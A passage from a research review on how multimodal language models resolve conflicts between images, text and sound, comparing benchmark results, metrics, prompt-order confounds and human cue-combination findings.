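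| GPT-4o | 27.1% | 18.0% | 49.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.4% | 52.1% | 80.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29.2% | 37.4% | 70.2% | 3.0% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 59.4% | 57.2% | 60.6% | 60.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 67.6% | 82.7% | 67.6% | 23.5% |

On photographs, seven of the ten models followed the text more often than the image. "Blind faith" in text describes the LLaVA models well, but not GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet. The low rates of following text on web pages are probably partly due to that task's prompt, which described the screenshot as the primary source and included a warning about adversarial attacks. Even so, inserting a fake brand name in the page's code cut Molmo-7B-D's accuracy at naming the brand from 87.4% to 41.4%.

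Weak vision explains some of the apparent preference for text. LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed misleading text in 84% of the maths conflicts, but it could answer only 35.8% of the maths questions from the image alone. The ratio can also understate how much misleading text reduces accuracy. Qwen2-VL-7B's ratio on photographs was 29%, but misleading text lowered its accuracy on them from 85.5% to 50.8%. Many of the newly wrong answers probably matched neither the image-only nor the text-only answer, perhaps only because the comparison required an exact match and the wording differed.

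Deng and colleagues suggest that the preference comes from training on far more text than images. They derive an upper limit on a model's expected error on multimodal data, which in simplified form is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{fit}} + \frac{N}{N+M}\,\varepsilon_{\text{cross}} + \text{sampling error}$$

where *N* is the number of text-only training examples and *M* the number of multimodal ones. The first term is the error of the best model available, and ε~cross~ is the largest possible gap between a model's errors on the two kinds of data. When *N* is much larger than *M*, nearly all of ε~cross~ counts towards the multimodal limit and almost none towards the matching limit for text. But the actual error may be well below its limit, and the result says nothing directly about conflicts. Their fine-tuning experiment is better evidence that training matters. After further training on 1,000 examples,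 some with misleading text, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy with misleading text rose from 28.7% to 71.3% on photographs.

The imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because some models built on text-trained language models favour images. In MC², 14 of the 21 models favoured text, but GPT-4o mini, all three Qwen2.5-VL models and the three largest InternVL3 models favoured the photograph. Larger models in a family followed the photograph more. InternVL3's vision ratio rose from 41.2% with 9 billion parameters to 81.5% with 78 billion, although LLaVA-OneVision's rose only from 26.3% with 7 billion to 30.1% with 72 billion.

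The results behind these averages vary widely by category. GPT-4o mini followed the photograph on 94.4% of the sport questions and the text on 3.2%. On counting questions, it followed the photograph on 19.4% and the text on 59.2%. Given either input alone, it had answered at least 97% of the questions in each category correctly.

Across ten models, the vision ratio also had a rank correlation of 0.96 with average scores on standard image benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that the ratio is a useful indicator. The correlation also suggests that their filter didn't fully separate preference from ability, because a better visual model may get stronger evidence from a photograph that a weaker model can also interpret correctly. The wording of the questions matters too. The right answer to "How many people are in the photo?" is the photograph's, but "What color are the trees?"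 could refer to either source.

### When the question gets harder

In *Mixed Signals*, Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025) graded their conflicts by difficulty. They gave five models the same problem as text and as a picture, then edited the text to support a different answer. The tasks included deciding whether two points in a network are connected, whether a function is convex or concave, and where a polynomial crosses zero. Their score, the percentage of replies that follow the image minus the percentage that follow the text, ranged from −74.4 to +56.8 across models and tasks.

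GPT-4o's results show how much the task matters:

| Task | Accuracy from text alone | Accuracy from image alone | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network connections | 92.9% | 96.0% | +52.3 |
| Convex or concave | 94.1% | 92.5% | −65.2 |
| Polynomial roots | 34.7% | 98.8% | +42.3 |
| Physics and chemistry | 92.9% | 84.8% | +19.1 |
| Spatial relations in photographs | 98.8% | 67.7% | +6.9 |

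GPT-4o's preference for the image on polynomial roots is unsurprising, since it could rarely solve those problems from the formula. The first two rows are more informative because GPT-4o did well with either input on both tasks, but strongly favoured the image on one and the text on the other.

Models tended to follow the text on easy problems and the image on harder ones. With first-degree polynomials, they mostly followed the formula, but from the second degree up they increasingly followed the plot. With networks of 32 or more links, most models followed only the drawing. Megagon Labs' *When Vision-language models get conflicting Information, Which Signal Does It Trust?*, the researchers' own summary, adds OpenAI's o4-mini to the models and reports that models favored the text when networks had fewer than ten links.

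"Harder" here mostly means that the text is harder to use. A higher-degree polynomial takes more work to solve, but the plot still marks its roots in red. The models may therefore be shifting towards the easier input, not towards images as such. Consistent with this, when Pezeshkpour and colleagues asked the stronger models which input would be easier to use, they usually named the one they had followed.

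However, their filter may exaggerate the shift. They kept only problems that a model solved when the image and text agreed, and then changed only the text. A model that overlooks the edit will repeat its earlier answer, which counts as following the image. Qwen2-VL-72B scored 50.7% on the network task from the text alone and 50.7% from the drawing alone, which is no better than guessing on a true-or-false question. Yet its preference score was +38.2 in favour of images, so it was probably repeating its earlier answers. A small edit is also easier to miss in the description of a large network, which would produce a shift towards images as difficulty rises. This objection applies less to GPT-4o, which solved 84.3% of the edited network problems from the text alone.

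The spatial task has a similar flaw in the opposite direction. Every statement was true according to its photograph and false according to the edited text. Given only the photograph, Qwen2-VL-72B was right 30.6% of the time, so it already leaned towards answering "false". Its score of −74.4, the strongest text preference in the study, may partly reflect this bias.

A forced choice also doesn't show whether the model noticed the conflict. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues allowed "Mismatch" as an answer, GPT-4o correctly distinguished conflicting from matching inputs in 87.3% of cases on the convexity task and 67.6% on the network task. A model that follows the text may therefore have been able to report the conflict if the prompt had offered that option.

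### Sound against text

Text has a bigger advantage over sound, at least in older audio models. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *When Audio and Text Disagree*, built MCR-Bench from 3,000 recordings of everyday sounds, emotional speech and vocal noises such as coughs. Each recording came with an accurate description, a misleading one and an unrelated one. The prompt said that the description might be accurate, inaccurate or irrelevant, and left the model to decide how to use it. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2-Audio, one of seven models tested:

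| Task | Sound alone | With accurate text | With misleading text | With unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about sounds | 87.5% | 100.0% | 1.5% | 75.5% |
| Vocal noises | 85.4% | 99.8% | 11.8% | 85.7% |
| Emotion in speech | 41.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% |

The first two rows are strong evidence, because Qwen2-Audio could answer most of those questions from the sound. The emotion results are weaker evidence. With misleading text, six of the seven models got at most 0.1% right, but none had got more than half right from the sound alone. A model that can't identify the emotion from the sound has little information with which to reject a wrong description of it. Audio-Flamingo2 was the most resistant to misleading text on questions about sounds, but its accuracy still fell from 68.0% to 35.3%.

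Unrelated text also changed accuracy on questions about sounds, lowering it from 70.0% to 55.3% for SALMONN-13B but raising it from 62.2% to 73.8% for the smaller SALMONN-7B. Some of the effect of misleading text may therefore come from the presence of any text, though this can't explain a fall to almost zero.

The main measure in MCR-Bench is the text influence rate. For misleading text, the published formula divides the number of answers that changed from right to wrong by the total number of items. The reported figures can't have been calculated this way. Qwen-Audio-Chat initially answered 87.8% of the questions about sounds correctly, so its rate could be at most 87.8%, but the reported rate is 98.3%. The figures make sense if the formula divides by the number of initially correct answers instead.

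As Billa points out, this metric measures how often adding text changes an answer, not how often the model follows the text in a conflict. That difference matters when comparing MCR-Bench with Billa's speech test, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash seldom followed the faulty transcript, but it can't explain the whole gap between the results. The speech test also used a different model, its questions were about spoken words, and its prompt told the model to answer from the audio.

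Results for tone of voice look more like MCR-Bench's. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes a later test with 2,000 conflicts across ten tasks involving tone of voice, in which models often chose the label the words implied over the one the sound supported. It also describes LISTEN, a test in which many models performed close to chance when the words gave no clue to the emotion. For those models, a test that sets words against tone mainly shows that they can't interpret the tone.

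### Text, images and sound together

Some models accept all three kinds of input, and most of them seem to favour images. In *Beyond Text-Dominance*, Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave ten such models 1,000 items in which a sentence, an image and a recording each depicted something different. For example, the sentence might say that a bird is squawking, while the image shows a vehicle and the recording contains music. The models had to choose which of three labels, one matching each input, best described what the item was "mainly about". A model with no preference would choose each label about a third of the time.

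Eight of the ten models chose the image's label more than half the time. Gemini 3 Flash chose it in 82% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 72%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro choosing the text's label in 7%. The two exceptions, Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, chose the text's label in 52% of cases. No model chose the sound's label in more than about a fifth of cases.

Yan and colleagues also tested the inputs in pairs. All ten models favoured images over text, images over sound, and text over sound. But Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 favoured text over images when a sound that supported neither was added. A preference measured with two inputs may therefore not hold with three.

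Yan and colleagues don't report how well the models recognised each input by itself, so the models could have neglected sound partly because they failed to recognise it, as in the emotion tests. The text was also at a disadvantage because it was a single plain sentence, whereas the texts in MC² average 39 words and often describe a whole scene. When someone sends a picture with a short sentence, it's reasonable to assume that the picture is the main subject.

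Yan and colleagues present the preference for images as a break from earlier vision-language models' preference for text. But Qwen2.5-VL, which doesn't accept sound, also favoured images in MC², so a model can show this preference without accepting all three inputs.

### Which disagreements are real?

Metrics can give very different impressions of the same replies, even when all of them are calculated correctly. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly from the image alone. With conflicting text, it gives the image's answer to 50 of those 90, the text's answer to 30 of the 100 questions, and something else to the remaining 20. Its vision ratio is 62.5% and its score on the scale used by Pezeshkpour and colleagues is +20, and both indicate a preference for images. But its text influence rate is 44%, because the text overturned 40 of 90 correct answers, which could look like a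 serious text bias.

The main results side by side:

| Study | Models | Inputs and task | What the score counts | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Ten vision-language models | Image and text: photographs, documents, maths, web pages | Text-following replies as a share of those following either input | On photographs, text for seven models and image for three |
| Zhang and colleagues | 21 vision-language models | Image and text: photographs | Image-following replies as a share of those following either input | Text for 14, image for seven |
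| Pezeshkpour and colleagues | Five vision-language models | Image and text: maths, science, spatial relations | Image-following percentage minus text-following percentage | Varies by task, with more image-following on harder problems |
| Wang and colleagues | Seven audio models | Sound and text: sounds, vocal noises, emotion | Correct answers overturned by misleading text | Text, usually by a wide margin |
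| Yan and colleagues | Ten models that take all three inputs | Image, text and sound: main subject | Share of replies that choose each input's label | Image for eight, text for two, sound neglected |

Qwen2-VL-7B appears to favour images in one study and text in another. On photographs, its text preference ratio was 29% in Deng and colleagues' test, but in MC² it followed the text in 84% of the replies that followed either input. Part of the gap comes from the replies that Deng and colleagues' ratio leaves out. With misleading text in their test, the model still answered about half of the questions correctly, so it can't have followed the text on much more than half, compared with 78% of all items in MC². Something other than the metric must account for the rest of the gap, such as the warning about errors, the two-option format or the texts themselves.

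Results can differ even on what appear to be the same items. *Beyond Modality Preference* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extended MC² with matching texts and tested four models on it. A Qwen2.5 model followed the photograph in 32.7% of conflicts and the text in 55.3%, a vision ratio of 37%, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found a ratio of 59.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Accuracy with a single input was also lower, at 84% from the photograph and 87% from the text, compared with about 99% for both in the original study. The two studies therefore probably posed the questions differently, although a difference in model size could also contribute. Whatever the cause, a vision ratio near 50% is weak evidence of which modality a model favours in general.

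Other differences are real. Older LLaVA models favour text in almost every test. LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed the text in 86% of conflicts over photographs in the test by Deng and colleagues and in 92% in MC², which used nearly the same measure. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) also found that LLaVA models strongly favoured text when it presented the same evidence either as text or as an image, while proprietary models leaned slightly towards the image. The differences between tasks are real too, because GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each reversed their preference from one task to another within a single study, with the same metric and high accuracy from either input.

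Newer models do not consistently favour either images or text. In the test by Pan and colleagues, Qwen3-VL followed the photograph in 47.3% of conflicts and the text in 42.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro strongly favoured images when asked what an example was mainly about, but misleading notes sharply lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy on the chest X-rays in MC-CXR.

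## Is it the modality that decides, or the information and its place in the prompt?

If a model follows the note instead of the chart, the reason may be the note's explicitness or position rather than its modality. The note gives the number outright, whereas the chart shows a bar that the model has to compare with an axis. The note may also come after the chart, closer to the question. To find out which difference matters, a researcher has to change one and hold the others fixed, for example by replacing the note with a picture of it, which keeps the words but changes the modality.

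### Replacing a recording with its transcript

Billa's speech test, ALME, is a good example of such a control. It contains 57,602 conflicts between a recording and its transcript, in English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Arabic, Japanese and Chinese. The two differ in a number, an adjective, a time or a negation. In one item, the speaker mentions three daughters and the transcript has two, and the model chooses between "three" and "two".

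The model gets one of four inputs, which are the recording alone, the transcript alone, the recording with a correct transcript, and the recording with the altered transcript. The third condition measures how well the model does when the sources agree. In the fourth, the prompt includes a warning that the transcript may be wrong and an instruction to answer from the recording. The score is the number of replies that follow the transcript divided by the number that follow either source.

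A high score could simply mean that the model is bad at following instructions about which source to trust. To check this, Billa transcribed the recordings with Whisper, a speech recognition system, and gave two of the models Whisper's transcript instead of the audio. The altered transcript and the reliability cues stayed the same, so the conflict was now between two texts.

| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
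|---|---|---|
| Followed the altered transcript over the recording | 16.6% | 23.2% |
| Followed the altered transcript over Whisper's transcript | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Correct from the recording alone | 97.2% | 92.7% |
| Correct from Whisper's transcript alone | 93.9% | 96.2% |

The models could follow the instruction almost perfectly when both sources were text. The text version was slightly easier because it left out 3,855 conflicts in which Whisper had misheard the key word, but this can't explain the gap. Even if the models had followed the altered transcript in all of those conflicts, they would still have followed it in 10.6% and 17.7% of the rest.

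Poor speech recognition doesn't explain why the models follow the altered text either. Gemini answered more questions correctly from the recordings than from Whisper's transcripts, yet it was ten times as likely to follow the altered text when it had the recording as when it had Whisper's transcript. Its accuracy from the recording alone was similar in English (97.7%) and Chinese (96.2%), but in conflicts it followed the altered transcript 8.1% of the time in English and 31.8% in Chinese. When Billa replaced the human speakers with synthetic voices, which have fewer accents and hesitations, the overall rate at which Gemini followed the altered text barely changed, and GPT-4o's fell only to 19.0%.

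Billa concludes that the models extract the information from speech but can't use it as easily when a text contradicts it. This argument has a gap, because two sources can both produce the right answer even if one gives stronger evidence than the other. The baseline shows that spoken words counted for less than the same words in writing, but not whether the model got weaker evidence from the sound or gave equally strong evidence less weight.

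ALME also suggests that explicitness may matter. Gemini followed the transcript in 29.2% of conflicts when the transcript contained a "not" that the speaker hadn't said, compared with 17.0% when the speaker had said "not" and the transcript lacked it. The other three models showed the same pattern. A word that is present may be harder to overlook than one that is missing, although the two groups used different sentences.

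### Newer audio models

Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o are now old models. Two later studies reused ALME's material, but neither repeated the transcript baseline. Gao and colleagues tested five open models, including Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral-Small, on a sample of the English conflicts. On average, the models followed the text 65.6% of the time, even though they answered 96.5% of the questions correctly from the same recordings without the text. So newer open models still follow text that they could have corrected from the audio. Without the transcript baseline, though, some of this could be a general failure to pick the right source.

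*Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) reports that six audio models followed the text even more often, in an average of 78% of conflicts over emotion, the speaker's identity and sarcasm. A transcript baseline wouldn't work for these conflicts, because a transcript doesn't record tone of voice. A researcher would have to replace the sound with a written description, such as "the speaker sounds angry", which is more explicit than the sound.

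In the original ALME study, Billa always put the recording before the transcript, so the models' apparent preference for text could partly reflect its position. In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, the other study that reused ALME, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) regenerated the speech and tested both orders on the two open models from the original. Qwen2-Audio chose the text's answer about 70% of the time when the text came last, but 47–50% of the time when the recording came last, which shows no preference. Ultravox favoured the text in either order, at 56–66%. Position therefore accounts for most of Qwen2-Audio's apparent preference but not for Ultravox's. Nobody has reported the same test for Gemini 2.0 Flash or GPT-4o on ALME. Swapping the two transcripts in Billa's baseline hardly affected either of those models, but that doesn't show what would happen with a recording and a transcript.

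### The same words as text and as a picture

The simplest way to hold content fixed between text and images is to render the text as an image. *Same Content, Different Answers* (Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) gave 15 models the same questions as text, as an image, and as a mixture of the two. It counted a question only if the model could also copy out every letter and digit in the image, so that a failure to read the text wouldn't be mistaken for a preference between modalities.

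The share of questions that a model answered identically in all three formats ranged from 6.6% to 90.7%. The low figures partly reflect a lack of ability, since a model that can't solve a problem may give a different wrong answer each time. Most models did better with text. GPT-4o mini, for example, got 84.4% of the questions from the exam benchmark MMLU right as text and 77.0% as pictures. This may be because models had seen such questions as text during training. On newly written equations, which no model could have seen, nine models did better with text and six with pictures. Van Sprang and colleagues conclude that models are inherently better with text, but the results on new equations support this only weakly.

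*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* tests whether a model accepts a passage that contradicts what it learned in training. Lee, Yoon and Kim first asked each question five times without any passage and kept it only if the model gave the same answer every time. They then supplied a passage supporting a different answer, either as text or as a picture of the text, and compared how often the model followed it:

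$$\text{gap} = 100 \times \frac{\text{rate for the picture} - \text{rate for the text}}{\text{rate for the picture} + \text{rate for the text}}$$

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had gaps of +42.9 and +22.6 on the two datasets, and GPT-5.4 had gaps of +15.3 and +3.8. Most open models had gaps close to zero, apart from the LLaVA models, which favoured text. A gap of +42.9 means Claude followed the picture two and a half times as often as the text, but the underlying rates could be 50% and 20%, or 5% and 2%.

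A model can have this preference for images and still solve problems better when they are given as text. To follow a passage, it only has to find an answer there, whereas an exam question or an equation requires further reasoning.

Legibility may explain some of LLaVA's preference for text. When Lee, Yoon and Kim prepared Qwen2.5-VL's images the way LLaVA does, as 336-by-336-pixel views, Qwen's gap fell from +9.7 to −37.2, close to LLaVA's −34.9. The smaller views probably made the passages harder to read, and the comparison included passages whether or not the model could copy them out. Resizing LLaVA's images by Qwen's rule barely narrowed its gap, perhaps because the images still went through LLaVA's own processing afterward.

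### Dilemmas in three forms

In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models moral dilemmas with no right answer, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. They kept the content the same across three versions. In the text version, the model read a short description. In the image version, it saw a video-game-style scene with the description printed in it. In the caption version, the model first described that picture and copied out the printed words, then decided from what it had written.

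The caption version splits the difference between text and image into two steps. Going from text to caption adds the details of the scene but keeps everything in words, and Yang and colleagues call the resulting change the context gap. Going from caption to image changes how the model receives the scene, and they call the resulting change the modality gap.

Given text, Llama-3.2-90B chose to act with a probability of about 0.1 when acting would save one person and kill ten, and 0.6 when it would save ten and kill one. Most models behaved similarly with captions. Given the image, Llama's probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 regardless of how many people would be saved or killed. Another test measured how the log-odds of acting changed when harming someone was the means of saving others rather than a side effect. For Llama, the change was −0.42 with text, −0.24 with captions and +0.06 with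 images. The context gap (text to captions) is therefore 0.18, and the modality gap (captions to images) is 0.30.

All six models could copy the printed text with more than 95% similarity, so Yang and colleagues attribute the modality gap to visual processing. But unlike the image version, the caption version makes the model write out the facts before it decides. A model that can copy the numbers when asked may not use them when it is only asked to decide. A fourth version, in which the model copies out the text and then decides with the image still in view, would separate these explanations. Gemini 2.5 Flash weighed the numbers more consistently across the three forms, but it often refused to answer from text or captions and almost never refused from images.

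### Photographs, recordings and statements

Most conflict tests set a photograph or a recording against a written statement, so a preference for images could be a preference for direct evidence over claims. In *Tri-PvP*, Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated the two by building 2,000 three-way conflicts between an image, a sound and a text, and presenting each in four versions. The image was either a photograph, say of a cat, or a picture of a sentence about a cat. The sound was either a real recording or a spoken sentence. The text was always a sentence.

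The image was the most followed source in 18 of the 20 combinations of five models and four versions, but how often models followed it depended on its form. With a spoken sentence as the sound, Qwen2.5-Omni followed photographs in 49.7% of cases and pictures of sentences in 12.7%. Sound showed the opposite pattern. With a photograph as the image, Gemma 4 followed spoken sentences in 25.4% of cases and real recordings in 0.9%. The neglect of sound that Yan and colleagues found may therefore be partly a neglect of sounds other than speech.

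These results all come from prompts with the image first. Piao and colleagues tested the other orders on two models and found that position mattered a great deal. When all three sources were sentences, Gemma 4 followed the image in 75.9% of cases with the image first, 17.4% with it in the middle and 46.1% with it last. Averaged over all six orders, it followed the image in 46.5% of cases, the text in 24.7% and the sound in 12.0%. Because the sources had the same form and the order was balanced, this is good evidence that one model really does prefer images, though the preference is much weaker than the usual image-first order suggests.

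### Swapping the two sources

The order of the inputs can reverse which modality a model prefers. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* also gave models two passages supporting different wrong answers, one as text and one as a picture. The table shows the gap for five of the 13 models on one dataset. If position adds to or subtracts from a fixed preference, the average gap across the two orders estimates that preference, and half the difference between the gaps estimates the effect of position. Both estimates are rough because the scale ends at ±100.

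| Model | Picture first | Picture last | Average | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +79.4 | +84.6 | +82.0 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +1.8 | +63.4 | +32.6 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −69.0 | +73.8 | +2.4 | 71.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | −93.0 | +58.8 | −17.1 | 75.9 |
| LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | −95.5 | −94.9 | −95.2 | 0.3 |

Claude favoured the picture and LLaVA the text in either order, whereas Qwen2.5-VL-7B mostly followed whichever came last. The preferred modality changed with the order for eight of the 13 models on this dataset and six on the other. Putting the picture last moved the gap towards the picture in 19 of the 26 comparisons, so *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* goes too far when it concludes from these changes that the preferred modality is "essentially arbitrary". Preferences do vary between datasets, though, and Claude's gaps on the second were only +4.3 and +19.4.

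*Same Evidence, Different Judgments* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of position more cleanly. Each prompt begins with an instruction to answer from the attachment, which is a photograph or a recording. The attachment and a conflicting description follow, and the question and two answer options come last. Only the order of the attachment and the description varies. When given the attachment without the description, the six models answered 88.3–99.4% of the questions correctly.

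Every model followed the attachment more often when it came after the description. The increase ranged from 9.8 to 28.1 percentage points across the 12 model-dataset pairs. The largest was for Idefics3, which rose from 66.9% to 95.0% on one set of photographs. Li and colleagues also measured the change in log-odds, and the averages ranged from 0.42 to 4.77. The smallest average shift would raise a 50% chance of following the attachment to 60%, and the largest would raise it to 99%.

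In one control, the description was about something unrelated, and changing the order usually made little difference. After subtracting that difference, the increase was still at least 9.4 points in every pairing, so the effect comes mainly from the conflict and not from reordering itself. A second control removed the image and swapped the order of a correct description and a conflicting one. The effect of order then ranged from −11.4 to +55.6 points, so position also affects conflicts between two texts, but not always in the same direction.

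Putting the attachment last didn't eliminate the advantage of text. In half of the 12 pairings, the model still chose the description's answer more often than the attachment's, against the instruction in the prompt. The descriptions were also more explicit than the attachments, so this remaining advantage isn't due to modality alone.

MCR-Bench always presented the sound and text in the same order, and misleading descriptions of the sounds brought accuracy close to zero. When Li and colleagues made the same swap there, putting the sound last and keeping the original warning, accuracy rose from 12.7% to 64.0% on vocal noises, but only from 1.4% to 18.4% on questions about everyday sounds. Position therefore explained much of the text's dominance on vocal noises, but much less of it on everyday sounds.

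### Position relative to the question

A source placed "last" can come after the competing source or after the question, and the effects differ. Zhang (2026), in *Where the Image Sits*, moved the image through the prompt without any conflicting text and determined each model's choice from the probabilities it assigned to the option letters. On average across seven models and six datasets, moving the image from the start to just before the question changed 4.2% of the choices and left accuracy the same. Moving it after the question and options changed 41.0% of the choices and lowered accuracy from 70.8% to 52.2%.

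*Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise reports higher accuracy when the image comes before the question. This is probably because each token in most language models can draw only on earlier tokens, so when the question comes first, the model processes it without any information from the image. These findings are compatible with the advantage of putting the attachment last when sources conflict, because Li and colleagues always put the question after both sources.

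### When the instruction moves with the evidence

Deng and colleagues had reported the opposite effect of order, with models relying more on text when the image came last. Li and colleagues reproduced this with Qwen2.5-VL-3B and the earlier study's prompt. Moving the image to the end lowered accuracy from 42.6% to 28.9%. But in that prompt, the image swapped places with a block containing the task instructions, a warning that the text might be wrong, and the misleading text, so moving the image also moved the instructions and the warning.

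Li and colleagues then kept the wording but fixed the instructions and the warning at the start, on 807 questions that the model could answer from either source alone:

| Version | Image first | Image last | Effect of moving the image last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions move | image, instructions and warning, text | instructions and warning, text, image | −28.6 points |
| Instructions fixed | instructions and warning, image, text | instructions and warning, text, image | +9.5 points |

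The question comes at the end of every prompt. The two image-last prompts have the same layout, so the 38.1-point difference must come from the image-first prompts. Following the image was much more common when the warning came between the image and the text than when it came before both. A warning may work better directly before the text it refers to. The earlier comparison attributed this effect to the image's position.

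This test used a single small model, so the size of the distortion may not carry over to others. The test undermines Deng and colleagues' conclusion about order, but not their finding that many models follow misleading text, because that finding doesn't depend on comparing orders. However, the rates they found apply only to prompts with a similar layout and warning.

### The controls a sound test needs

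None of these studies rules out every alternative explanation. ALME matches the words but keeps the recording first, while Li and colleagues vary the order but compare photographs with more explicit descriptions. For the chart and the note, a sound test would combine the following controls:

| Control | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Ask the question with the chart alone and the note alone, and have the model read out the relevant figure | Mistaking a failure to read the chart for a preference for text |
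| Make a second version in which the chart gives 60 and the note gives 40 | Mistaking the model's prior for a preference |
| Replace the chart with a sentence giving its figure, so that both sources are text | Blaming the modality for a general failure to follow the right source |
| Show that sentence as a picture, against the typed note | Mistaking a preference for explicit statements for a preference for text |
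| Present the chart and the note in both orders | Mistaking a preference for the later source for a preference for its modality |
| Keep the instructions, warnings and question in the same place throughout | Crediting the evidence with an effect of moving the instructions |
| Repeat the swap with an unrelated note | Mistaking a general effect of reordering for an effect on the conflict |
| Repeat the swap with two conflicting notes and no chart | Treating an effect that also occurs between texts as specific to images |
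| Reverse the order of the answer options | Mistaking a preference for the first or second option for a preference for a source |

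## Does a model weigh its inputs by how reliable they are?

A model may be right to follow the note instead of the chart, for example if the chart is blurred and the note is clear. Preferring one modality is a fault only if the model ignores how reliable each input is. Research on human perception provides a rule for how much to trust each source, and several studies have tested whether models follow it.

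### How people combine their senses

How much people rely on vision over touch depends on what they are judging and how clearly they can see it. Early experiments suggested that one sense simply overrules another. In a classic study by Rock and Victor, people grasped a square while looking at it through a lens that made it appear rectangular, and they perceived almost entirely the shape they saw, an effect psychologists called visual capture. But touch counts about as much as vision when people judge how rough a surface is, and *Effects of Haptic Information on the Perception of Dynamic 3-D Movement* describes an experiment in which blurring the view with stained glass reduced vision's influence.

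Ernst and Banks (2002) proposed that each sense counts in proportion to its reliability. People in their experiment judged the height of a raised ridge, about 55 mm high, by sight, touch or both. They saw the ridge through 3D glasses and felt it through devices that pushed back against the thumb and index finger. Ernst and Banks first tested each sense alone. Using touch, people could tell two ridges apart when the heights differed by about 8.5%. Using sight, they needed a difference of 4% with a clear image and 20% with the noisiest one. From these thresholds, the rule predicts a weight for sight of about 0.82 with the clear image and 0.15 with the noisiest.

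Ernst and Banks then made the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 mm and found which ordinary ridge people judged equally tall. People gave sight less weight as the noise increased, much as the rule predicted. The noise level varied randomly between trials, so people must have adjusted the weights within the one second each ridge was presented.

Alais and Burr (2004), in *The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration*, found the same pattern with sight and hearing. People judged the position of a blob of light and a simultaneous click. When the blob was small, the perceived position followed the light, which is why a ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the puppet. When the blob was very blurred, the perceived position followed the click. At intermediate levels of blur, it was close to the average of the two positions.

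The rule also predicts that people judge more precisely with both senses than with either alone, which would not happen if they picked one sense at random on each trial. When the two senses were about equally precise, the rule predicted an improvement by a factor of 1.414, and the average across six people was 1.425. However, the people Alais and Burr tested had practised extensively, and an earlier study of distance judgements had found that vision counted for more than the rule predicts. In *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, Allen and Goldreich (2026) tested the rule within the sense of touch against two simpler ones, relying on the better cue alone and taking a plain average. They concluded that people combine the cues optimally.

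### The rule applied to the chart and the note

The rule assumes that each source is right on average and that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, as *Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* sets out. If σ~i~ is the typical error of source *i* (its standard deviation, whose square is the variance), the weights and the combined error are

$$w_i = \frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2} \qquad\qquad \sigma_{\text{combined}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}}$$

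Suppose a model reads 40 from the chart, with a typical error of 2, and 60 from the note, a rough estimate with a typical error of 4. One over the variance is 1/4 for the chart and 1/16 for the note, which gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The best estimate is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 44. Its typical error is about 1.8, slightly smaller than the chart's.

A model could produce the same average without combining the chart and the note. If it copied the chart on 80% of trials and the note on the other 20%, its answers would average 44, but each would be close to 40 or 60. On questions where the sources agreed apart from random error, its typical error would be about 2.5, larger than if it always used the chart. So a weight of 0.8 alone doesn't show that a model combines its inputs as people do.

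The rule also fits this example poorly. With errors of 2 and 4, two readings of the same quantity should typically differ by about 4.5, but these differ by 20. More likely, one source is wrong or refers to a different year, in which case 44 is probably a bad answer. Ernst and Banks kept the differences within 11% and expected that people might discount one sense if the gap were larger. Many conflict tests for models use contradictions that allow no compromise, such as green trees against white ones, so reliability can only affect which source the model chooses.

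### BayesBench

*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) tested nine models on BayesBench, a benchmark of tasks borrowed from perception research. The models estimate the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two line lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and the duration of a conversation from its transcript. The first three tasks come as text, as an image, or as both. The text versions draw the lines with keyboard characters and describe the path in words.

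The efficiency measure compares a model's error when it has both inputs with the error of a reference that combines the model's own text-only and image-only answers by the reliability rule:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{error of the reference}}{\text{error of the model}}$$

A value below 1 means the model did worse than the rule would have with the same readings. Ma and colleagues average two versions of this measure, one of which first uses the true values to correct the answers for bias.

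GPT-5 Mini was among the most accurate models but combined its inputs poorly. On the path task, its error was 0.01 with text alone and 0.2 with the image alone, on a scale where always guessing the middle of the range scores 1. The formula would give the image a weight of about 0.0025, but adding the image still pulled the model's answers away from its nearly perfect text-only ones.

The failure is real, but the efficiency measure can exaggerate it. When the reference error is about 0.01, an error of 0.05 with both inputs would give an efficiency of only 0.2, even though that error would be far lower than any model's error from the image alone. GPT-5 Mini was also the only model whose reasoning Ma and colleagues couldn't switch off. It may have calculated the distance step by step from the text, and done so less carefully when it also had the image.

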